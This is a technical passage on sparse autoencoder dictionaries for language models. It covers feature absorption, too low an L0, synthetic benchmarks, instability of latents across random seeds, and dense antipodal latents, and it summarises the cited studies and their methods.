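In one layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

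To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero. They measured the effect on the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. On "short", removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then took the probe's direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the test. With $\hat{w}$ for the probe's direction at length one and $d$ for the latent's decoder direction, what remains is

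$$d' = d - (d \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Removing the latent now had no significant effect. A component with a similarity of 0.12 makes up only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the direction's squared length, yet it accounts for the latent's effect on spelling.

Unlike the synthetic data, this experiment gives good reason to think the "starts with S" direction is a feature of the model, because the later layers use it even when a latent for a particular word has written it. Latent 6510 represents that feature on most S words but not all. No information is lost, since the dictionary as a whole still describes "short" correctly. But a researcher who reads only the texts that activate latent 6510 may wrongly assume that it fires on every S word.

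The researchers also intervened by turning off the latent for a word's true first letter and turning on the latent for another letter at its usual strength. This changed some words completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, since turning off the "S" latent can't change a word on which it was already inactive, but other faults could too.

### Counting splits and absorbed words

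A latent can also miss words because of ordinary feature splitting. In one layer 0 dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens with a capital "L". Each misses many L words, but a researcher can easily find and label both. To separate such cases from absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained probes limited to $k$ latents and increased $k$ one at a time. If an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent helped much, so they counted no split.

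They then look for words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent. Such a word counts as absorbed if it meets two conditions:

- One latent has a larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent, by at least 1.0 on the score difference described above.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe classifies 1,000 S words correctly, the "S" latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 40 of those meet both conditions, the rate is 4%. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that quite different thresholds would have given similar results. For instance, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well as 1.0.

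They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The effect of width makes sense, because a wider dictionary has more room for latents that represent single words, and each of these can absorb a letter. The rate varied a lot from letter to letter, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in L1 and TopK dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, although they tested only a few.

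The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It excludes words for which two latents share the absorbed direction, as well as partial absorption, in which the main latent fires weakly. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but they can't confirm it with this method.

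They propose a looser alternative that doesn't require removing any latents. It calculates how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes:

$$\text{share of latent } l = \frac{f_l\,(d_l \cdot \hat{w})}{x \cdot \hat{w}}$$

Here $f_l$ is the latent's activation and $d_l$ is its decoder direction. This version works at every layer and can include several absorbing latents at once, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses what those latents write. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has its own absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes this score as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover, and reports high scores at low L0.

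Spelling makes a clean test, but it is an unusual task. "Short" starts with S by definition, so the hierarchy has no exceptions, and many individual words have their own latents. Few other concepts have a complete set of correct labels. For example, researchers can't list every case that a latent for deception should cover. The argument about sparsity applies to any hierarchy, but these experiments don't show how often absorption affects concepts other than spelling.

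Some definitions of absorption don't depend on spelling, but they differ. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats concepts as sets of inputs, with the child concept's set inside the parent's. Absorption occurs when the parent's latent fails to fire on a part of the child's set that has nonzero probability. This definition doesn't require another latent to fire in its place, so it also includes simple misses.

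Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word for nearly the reverse case, in which children such as "apple" and "pear" merge into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose $k$ children are active and leaving out each child's specific part adds $\alpha^2$ to the error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, separate latents for the children cost $k\lambda$, while a single latent for the parent costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The two costs are equal at

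$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Above this penalty, the single parent latent gives a lower loss. This uses fewer latents but loses detail, whereas in the first-letter case the dictionary keeps the detail and the general latent becomes unreliable.

### Setting L0 too low

Absorption requires a hierarchy, or something close to one, and it can leave the reconstruction perfect. Another fault can occur without a hierarchy, when some features are correlated and the autoencoder can use fewer latents than there are features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the average input has two. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

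A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers started a second autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the four unrelated features all took on some of the fifth feature's direction. When the fifth feature tended not to occur with the others, those latents took on a negative amount of its direction.

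A simplified case shows why mixing correlated features into one latent can improve reconstruction. Suppose feature $b$ is present on 40% of inputs but no latent fires for it, and the autoencoder's constant term supplies its average, $0.4b$. If $b$ is present on 60% of the inputs where the latent for feature $a$ fires, the reconstruction there is short by $0.2b$ on average. Adding $0.2b$ to that latent's output lowers the average squared error on those inputs by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If $b$ is present on 20% of them, adding $-0.2b$ gives the same improvement. If the features are uncorrelated, the best correction is zero. Because most pairs of topics rarely occur together, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a language model's latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

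They repeated the experiment with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but kept many correct latents, while with an L0 of 5 every latent was wrong to some degree. They then built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one, so minimising the loss at this L0 leads to the wrong dictionary. Ranking training methods by how well they reconstruct at a given L0 would therefore mean rejecting a method that found the true features.

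An L0 that is too low early in training also causes lasting errors. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, but the autoencoder recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing the true features. Most decoder directions should have almost no overlap with an arbitrary activation vector if each latent represents one feature, and more overlap if latents mix many features. They ranked the overlaps for each batch of inputs and recorded the value well down the ranking, where the latents should be inactive. In the 50-feature data, this value was lowest at the true L0.

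They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents at a time were also most accurate near that value, across more than 100 tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma, both measures gave a best L0 of about 200 to 250. Most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

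Two indirect measures agree on the best L0, but its exact value is uncertain. At layer 5 of Gemma, the overlap stayed almost flat above an L0 of 200, so the overlap mainly rules out values that are too low. The first-letter test gave a different answer for the same model. Its best latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

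The two studies use different dictionaries and tasks, but there may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had mixed more features, so using one L0 for the whole dictionary may be a compromise, as using one width is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers, and their synthetic features are all single directions.

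### A larger synthetic benchmark

Small synthetic tests do not show whether the same faults matter in data with thousands of features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be present at a time. Features also vary in frequency and have some additional correlations. An input contains 34 features on average. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on these data, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45.

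No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. Each latent was scored as a classifier for the feature closest to its direction. The best average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features. As in the first-letter test, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents mix correlated features.

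The dictionaries do worse than the probes even though every feature here is a single direction by construction. Their poor results therefore can't be blamed on features that are not single directions, which is a common defence of sparse autoencoders that do poorly on language models. However, the dictionaries have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so they could not have represented them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any dictionary for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or what kind of hierarchy would be realistic.

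Known features can also be used to check benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same synthetic data to check several SAEBench scores. The spurious correlation removal score measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. When the test removed many latents, dictionaries closer to the true features tended to score worse. On Gemma 2 2B, this score and a related one also fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as though training made the dictionaries worse. The most reliable score Chanin tested measures how well a few latents can classify text, averaged over 113 datasets. The synthetic data can't validate ratings based on written explanations, because the synthetic features have no text to explain. Chanin left out the absorption score because it measures one specific fault rather than general quality.

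### Firing on new text of the same kind

The tests so far need a list of what each latent should detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, instead use the texts that activate a latent as the standard. They collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. For example, a latent that fires on passages about watermelons should also fire on new passages about watermelons. They don't give GPT-4.1-mini an explanation of the latent, because in early trials explanations were often too general and made the new passages less likely to activate it.

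The first dictionary tested this way had about 1 million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, including most of the 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability rating. But 82 of those 1,347 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. The texts that activate a latent can therefore share a clear theme even when the latent fails to fire on much of the other text on that theme.

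The low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare individual passages with a latent's activating texts without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The check used 102 passages, and at least one rater was an author.

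Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. At a fixed width, it rose with L0. Both trends resemble those for absorption, which Tian and colleagues describe as a special case of low sensitivity. However, their test doesn't show whether another latent activates instead on the passages that a latent misses, so absorption may account for only some of the decline.

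The comparison across widths also depends on which latents the researchers could test. They excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The decline in sensitivity remained after they controlled for how often latents fire, but they know little about how sensitive the excluded latents are.

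Some very specific latents may also score low because what distinguishes them is hard to see. For example, a language model imitating the texts that activate the base64 latent for decodable strings might write random characters, and a human rater would probably not notice the difference. The latent would then get a low score for correctly staying inactive on text outside its category.

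## Comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Dictionaries of different widths come from different training setups, so we should expect some differences between them. A stricter test changes only the seed, the number that determines the initial random weights. If a model's activity has one natural set of units and training can find it, two runs on the same data should learn the same latents.

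### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may be unrelated to latent 12 in another. Researchers pair them by the cosine similarity of their directions, often with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 from one run has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2 from the other run, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing the closest two first, A1 and B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

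Every latent gets a partner this way, however poor the match, so researchers count only pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. They also have to choose whether to compare encoder rows or decoder columns. Under a strict rule, they match the two separately and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities reach the threshold.

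The result depends heavily on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two BatchTopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 85% of latents. The share that also met the threshold was 73% at 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

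### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under the strict rule with a threshold of 0.7, the runs shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia model. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

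Many of the latents without a counterpart are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on the detection test. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague explanation that scored 0.56. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but any single dictionary leaves out some interpretable latents that another run would have found.

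These results show that TopK training on these activations doesn't produce a unique set of features. The model could still have a unique set that the training method misses. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local optima, so different starting points can lead to different solutions, though they had expected the solutions to overlap more.

The overlap fell as dictionaries got wider or had more active latents per token (a higher L0), and it rose with longer training. Absorption gets worse when L0 is low, so the effect of L0 is a reason to doubt that absorption is the main cause. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used ReLU, smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule, could match 94% of latents between dictionaries of equal width.

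Shared starting weights can also create matches. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all of Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 started from the same seed. This may partly explain why another group was able to match latents between the dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

### A stability score for each latent

Two runs can show how many latents recur, but not whether a given latent recurs reliably. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They took one run as the reference and scored each of its latents by the share of the other 95 runs that contain a similar decoder direction:

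$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $d_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in run $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 93 of the 95 runs scores 0.98. The researchers call latents stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below. The score allows several latents to share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents.

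The average score was about 0.75, much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but it doesn't take encoders into account and comes from a narrower dictionary on a different model. In the comparison of activation functions, 52% of this dictionary's latents were stable and 10% unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the two groups matter by setting latents to zero. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which removed about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions, probably in part because stable latents reach high activations more often.

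Explanations of stable and unstable latents also differ. Among latents with good explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar constructions. Using only the text of 100 new explanations, GPT-5 classified the latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

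The score also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights, which automated ratings had largely failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high detection scores. Recurrence therefore depends partly on what the model has learned, not only on the text or the dictionary training method.

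### How a plane can recur when its axes don't

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. Picture activation vectors spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Latents can't have negative activations, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can rebuild every point exactly:

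| Point on the circle | Code in run A (0°, 120°, 240°) | Code in run B (60°, 180°, 300°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 30° | 1.15, 0.58, 0 | 1.15, 0, 0.58 |
| 60° | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Suppose the data points are spread evenly around a circle, and run A learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240° while run B learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Run A has the sparser code for the point at 0°, and run B has the sparser code for the point at 60°. Averaged over the circle, the two are equally sparse, so the loss favors neither. Each direction is 60° from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared even though both sets of directions span the same plane. If the points instead clustered at 0°, 120° and 240°, run A's directions would give a sparser code, and the loss would favor them in every run.

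Dictionaries trained from different seeds can differ more in a larger subspace. In a plane, two randomly chosen sets of axes are often within 45 degrees of each other, but in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are axes of this kind. They measure how many dimensions a set of directions fills using effective rank, which is low when most of the variation lies along a few directions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, a sample of unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable latents. The main subspace of one run's unstable latents also captured a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own subspace did.

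This evidence for shared subspaces is weaker than it seems, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 65% of any direction's squared length. More convincingly, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 of about 0.73 for latents that never recurred. The unstable latents therefore lie in a similar part of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

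They also built synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK dictionaries almost always recovered the 80, but the latents matched to the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. All the runs used data built from the same 100 features, so dictionaries from different seeds can disagree even when there is a correct set of features to recover.

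But a free choice of axes can't fully explain that result. Even three evenly spaced latents in the plane would lie within the threshold of about three quarters of all directions in it, so a recurrence rate of only one quarter suggests that many of these latents lay partly outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have identified one possible mechanism but have not shown that it produces every unstable latent.

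### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject the conclusion that researchers should accept instability. They argue that consistency between runs should be a standard measure of a dictionary's quality, and that suitable training can make it high. Their measure is the average similarity of matched decoder directions:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

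where $m$ is the width, $d'$ stands for the other run's directions and $\pi$ is the best one-to-one matching. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M scored about 0.80.

The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that recurred. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or four fifths could have 0.95 and the rest 0.20. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each architecture that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best they could achieve than to a typical result. The result doesn't contradict the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, who used a wider dictionary on an MLP and required the encoders to match as well.

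Similarity depended strongly on how often a latent fired, which their averages don't show. The 127 rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most frequent, some of which fire on a large share of tokens, had a mean of 0.96. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how closely the explanations of matched latents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

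It is still unclear which architecture is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK ahead of ReLU on Pythia 160M, and attribute ReLU's lower score to its many rarely active latents. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite:

| Activation function | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
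| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU dictionaries were by far the most stable but reconstructed worst. JumpReLU reconstructed as well as TopK with a third as many unstable latents, though it needed 93 active latents instead of 80. Stability also depends on the model. In TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 2% of the latents were unstable at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

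In response to objections, Song and colleagues argue that even if a dictionary is only a useful description, it is more useful when its parts are stable, because researchers can reuse their labels instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch. They accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured consistency. They also argue that researchers can't skip this step and study circuits directly, because nobody can check a circuit whose parts change from run to run.

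### Agreement and correctness

Song and colleagues also propose using consistency as a stand-in for correctness when the true features are unknown. In synthetic data with 16 features and 16 latents, consistency and correctness rose together during training, and TopK matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But they gave TopK the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

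In another of their experiments, with 160 latents for 80 true features, the best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each run recovered nearly all the true features, and the spare latents differed between runs. Low agreement can therefore come from excess width, which would also fit the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in wider dictionaries.

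High agreement can be just as misleading, because two runs share the same loss function and any bias in it. In the synthetic absorption experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the dictionary that absorbs the general feature has a lower loss than the correct one, so training favours the same wrong latent whatever the seed. Two runs could therefore agree perfectly on a latent that matches none of the features used to generate the data.

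Choosing L0, the number of active latents, by consistency carries a similar risk. Song and colleagues suggest choosing the L0 that gives the highest agreement, and report that agreement drops when L0 is too low or too high. On GPT-2, though, TopK dictionaries became steadily more stable as L0 fell from 80 to 32, the lowest value tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated features. A researcher who looks only at agreement could therefore choose a dictionary that is more reproducible but less accurate.

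### Whether more data helps

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether too little training data explains the instability. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained BatchTopK dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Under the strict rule at 0.7, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so two dictionaries can reconstruct about equally well even when most of their latents differ.

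These comparisons don't show how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would agree, so there is no upper bound to compare the 29% with. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. Of the three matched pairs the researchers describe, two have the same index in both dictionaries, including a pair with a similarity below 0.2, which would be very unlikely with independent seeds. If the starting weights were the same, the match rates are probably higher than independent runs would give.

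Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it converge as the data grow, but they assume that a single dictionary minimizes the loss and that training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the circle example, adding data does not determine which one training finds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of tokens used for training dictionaries on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

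### When two latents count as the same

All these counts depend on what it means for two latents to be the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity compares the directions that two latents write, activation similarity compares when and how strongly they fire, and causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each is removed. If the two latents have activations $u_t$ and $v_t$ on token $t$, their activation similarity is

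$$\frac{\sum_t u_t\,v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

where each sum runs over all the tokens of the text. The researchers prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can write the same direction and never fire on the same token, or always fire together and write perpendicular directions. If the later layers respond linearly, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. Latents that never fire together then have a causal similarity of zero, however alike their decoders are.

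One-to-one matching also handles splitting badly. Suppose one run has a single latent, and the other has three latents with the same direction that divide its activity among them. If the three account for 50%, 30% and 20% of its squared activation, their activation similarities to the single latent are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, the square roots of these shares. A one-to-one matching pairs the single latent with one of the three and leaves the other two without a true counterpart, although both runs represent the same content.

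Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport instead. They weight each latent by its share of the total squared activation, then find the way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the smallest total penalty, where moving weight between dissimilar latents carries a larger penalty. A latent's weight can go to several counterparts, so in the example it would divide 50, 30 and 20. With absorption, part of the general latent's weight would go to the more specific latent that has taken over its role.

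A pair of latents, one from each of two runs on a very small model of children's stories, shows how this changes the answer. Both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the smaller latent's weight went to the larger one, but this made up only 54.76% of the larger one's weight. Almost half of what the larger latent does therefore has its counterparts in other latents.

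The method also shows where runs differ. In GPT-2 Small and two other models, the researchers ranked latents by their squared activation on separate text. The weakest latents, which together held about 10% of the total, accounted for 28–40% of the measured difference between dictionaries. The strongest, with about 50% of the total, accounted for 16–29%. This is consistent with the finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, but strong latents also differ between runs.

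Activation similarity also depends on the text. In the small story model, the same dictionaries differed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, but the larger models showed no consistent difference of this kind. A match by activation therefore holds only for the kind of text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues add that such a match doesn't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the model in the same way.

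## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

In Song and colleagues' comparison of seeds, the latents that fired most often were also the most reproducible. Some of them fire too often to fit the method's assumption that few features are present at once. In the earlier example of two features stored in a single dimension, the readout almost never fails when both are rare, but it fails on one in four inputs if each is independently present on half of them.

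Dense latents, those that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, are also hard to describe. Researchers usually compare texts where a latent fires with texts where it doesn't, but a dense latent fires somewhere in most passages. If a latent fired on 10% of tokens at random, only about 3% of 32-token passages would contain no firings. Real firings cluster, so the true share is probably higher. The strongest examples don't help much either. If a latent fires on 500,000 of a million tokens, the top 20 examples may have little in common with the rest.

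Some properties of text, such as being far into a document, apply to a large share of tokens. If the model represents such properties, a dictionary without dense latents would misdescribe it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Josh Batson write that their team had often assumed instead that dense latents were uninterpretable noise. If that assumption is right, better training should get rid of them.

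### How many dense latents there are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted firings on about 10 million tokens for their dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B. Under 0.06% of latents, or about 80, were dense, even in the dictionaries with the highest L0. These few latents can still account for much of L0. At an L0 of 100, one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as about 650 average latents.

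Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more dense latents (those firing on over 10% of tokens) than Gated ones, an earlier design trained with an L1 penalty, though the share fell close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries. At a threshold of 1%, Gated dictionaries had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and sometimes considerably more. Dense latents tended to be less interpretable than others. The researchers suggest that Gated dictionaries may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents. If so, JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction comes partly from latents that tend to be harder to interpret.

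The percentage also depends on the dictionary's width. Figures in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 105 of 16,384 latents (0.6%) are dense in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. That percentage is ten times the one in the wider dictionaries, but the number of dense latents is only slightly higher. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that the number of dense latents doesn't grow in proportion to the width.

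Some dense latents recur across dictionaries. Gao and colleagues examined autoencoders with different widths and other settings for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and the two densest latents always represented the same things. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly later in the text. The other is active on about 35% and fires more strongly earlier in the text, excluding the first position. They also kept finding a latent for repetition, active on about 20% of tokens, although a random sample of its firings usually looked unrelated.

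### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activity. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that the dense latents span. They then removed this subspace from every activation vector. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the new vectors are

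$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

Finally, they trained a new dictionary on these vectors, and it had almost no dense latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, it should have produced them here too. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents instead, and the dictionary trained on those vectors had many more dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

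Insufficient training doesn't explain dense latents either. Their number settled within roughly the first 100,000 training steps and stayed stable afterwards.

So dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but this experiment doesn't show that the language model uses it. Any method that minimises squared error will favour a direction along which the vectors vary a lot on every token, whether or not later layers use it. The control removed the same number of non-dense latents, which probably accounted for less of the variance. Removing directions with equal variance would have been a stricter control.

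### Two latents for one line

Most very dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which researchers call antipodal pairs. The cause is that a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model represents position in the text as a coordinate $c$ along a direction $v$, with negative values early in the text and positive values late. One latent can write only the positive half of this line, so the dictionary needs another for the negative half:

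$$c\,v = \max(c, 0)\,v + \max(-c, 0)\,(-v)$$

If $c$ is positive on 55% of tokens and negative on 45%, the two latents have those densities, and exactly one of them is active on each token. With a threshold or TopK, neither is active when $c$ is close to zero. Gao and colleagues found a late-position latent and an early-position latent that look like such a pair, although they don't describe the two latents that way. The densities are 40% and 35%, so neither latent fires on a quarter of tokens, and the researchers suspect that TopK prevents both from firing at lower values.

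To measure how common these pairs are, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score. With $e_i$ for its encoder row and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another latent's encoder and decoder both point in the opposite direction, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents with a density above 30% scored over 0.9. Density and antipodality were correlated in JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, on both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

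Gao and colleagues had also noticed pairs with opposite directions among the ten densest latents, but interpreted them as a failure of optimisation. In their dictionaries, the less dense latent of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that it cancels out the denser latent's mistaken activations.

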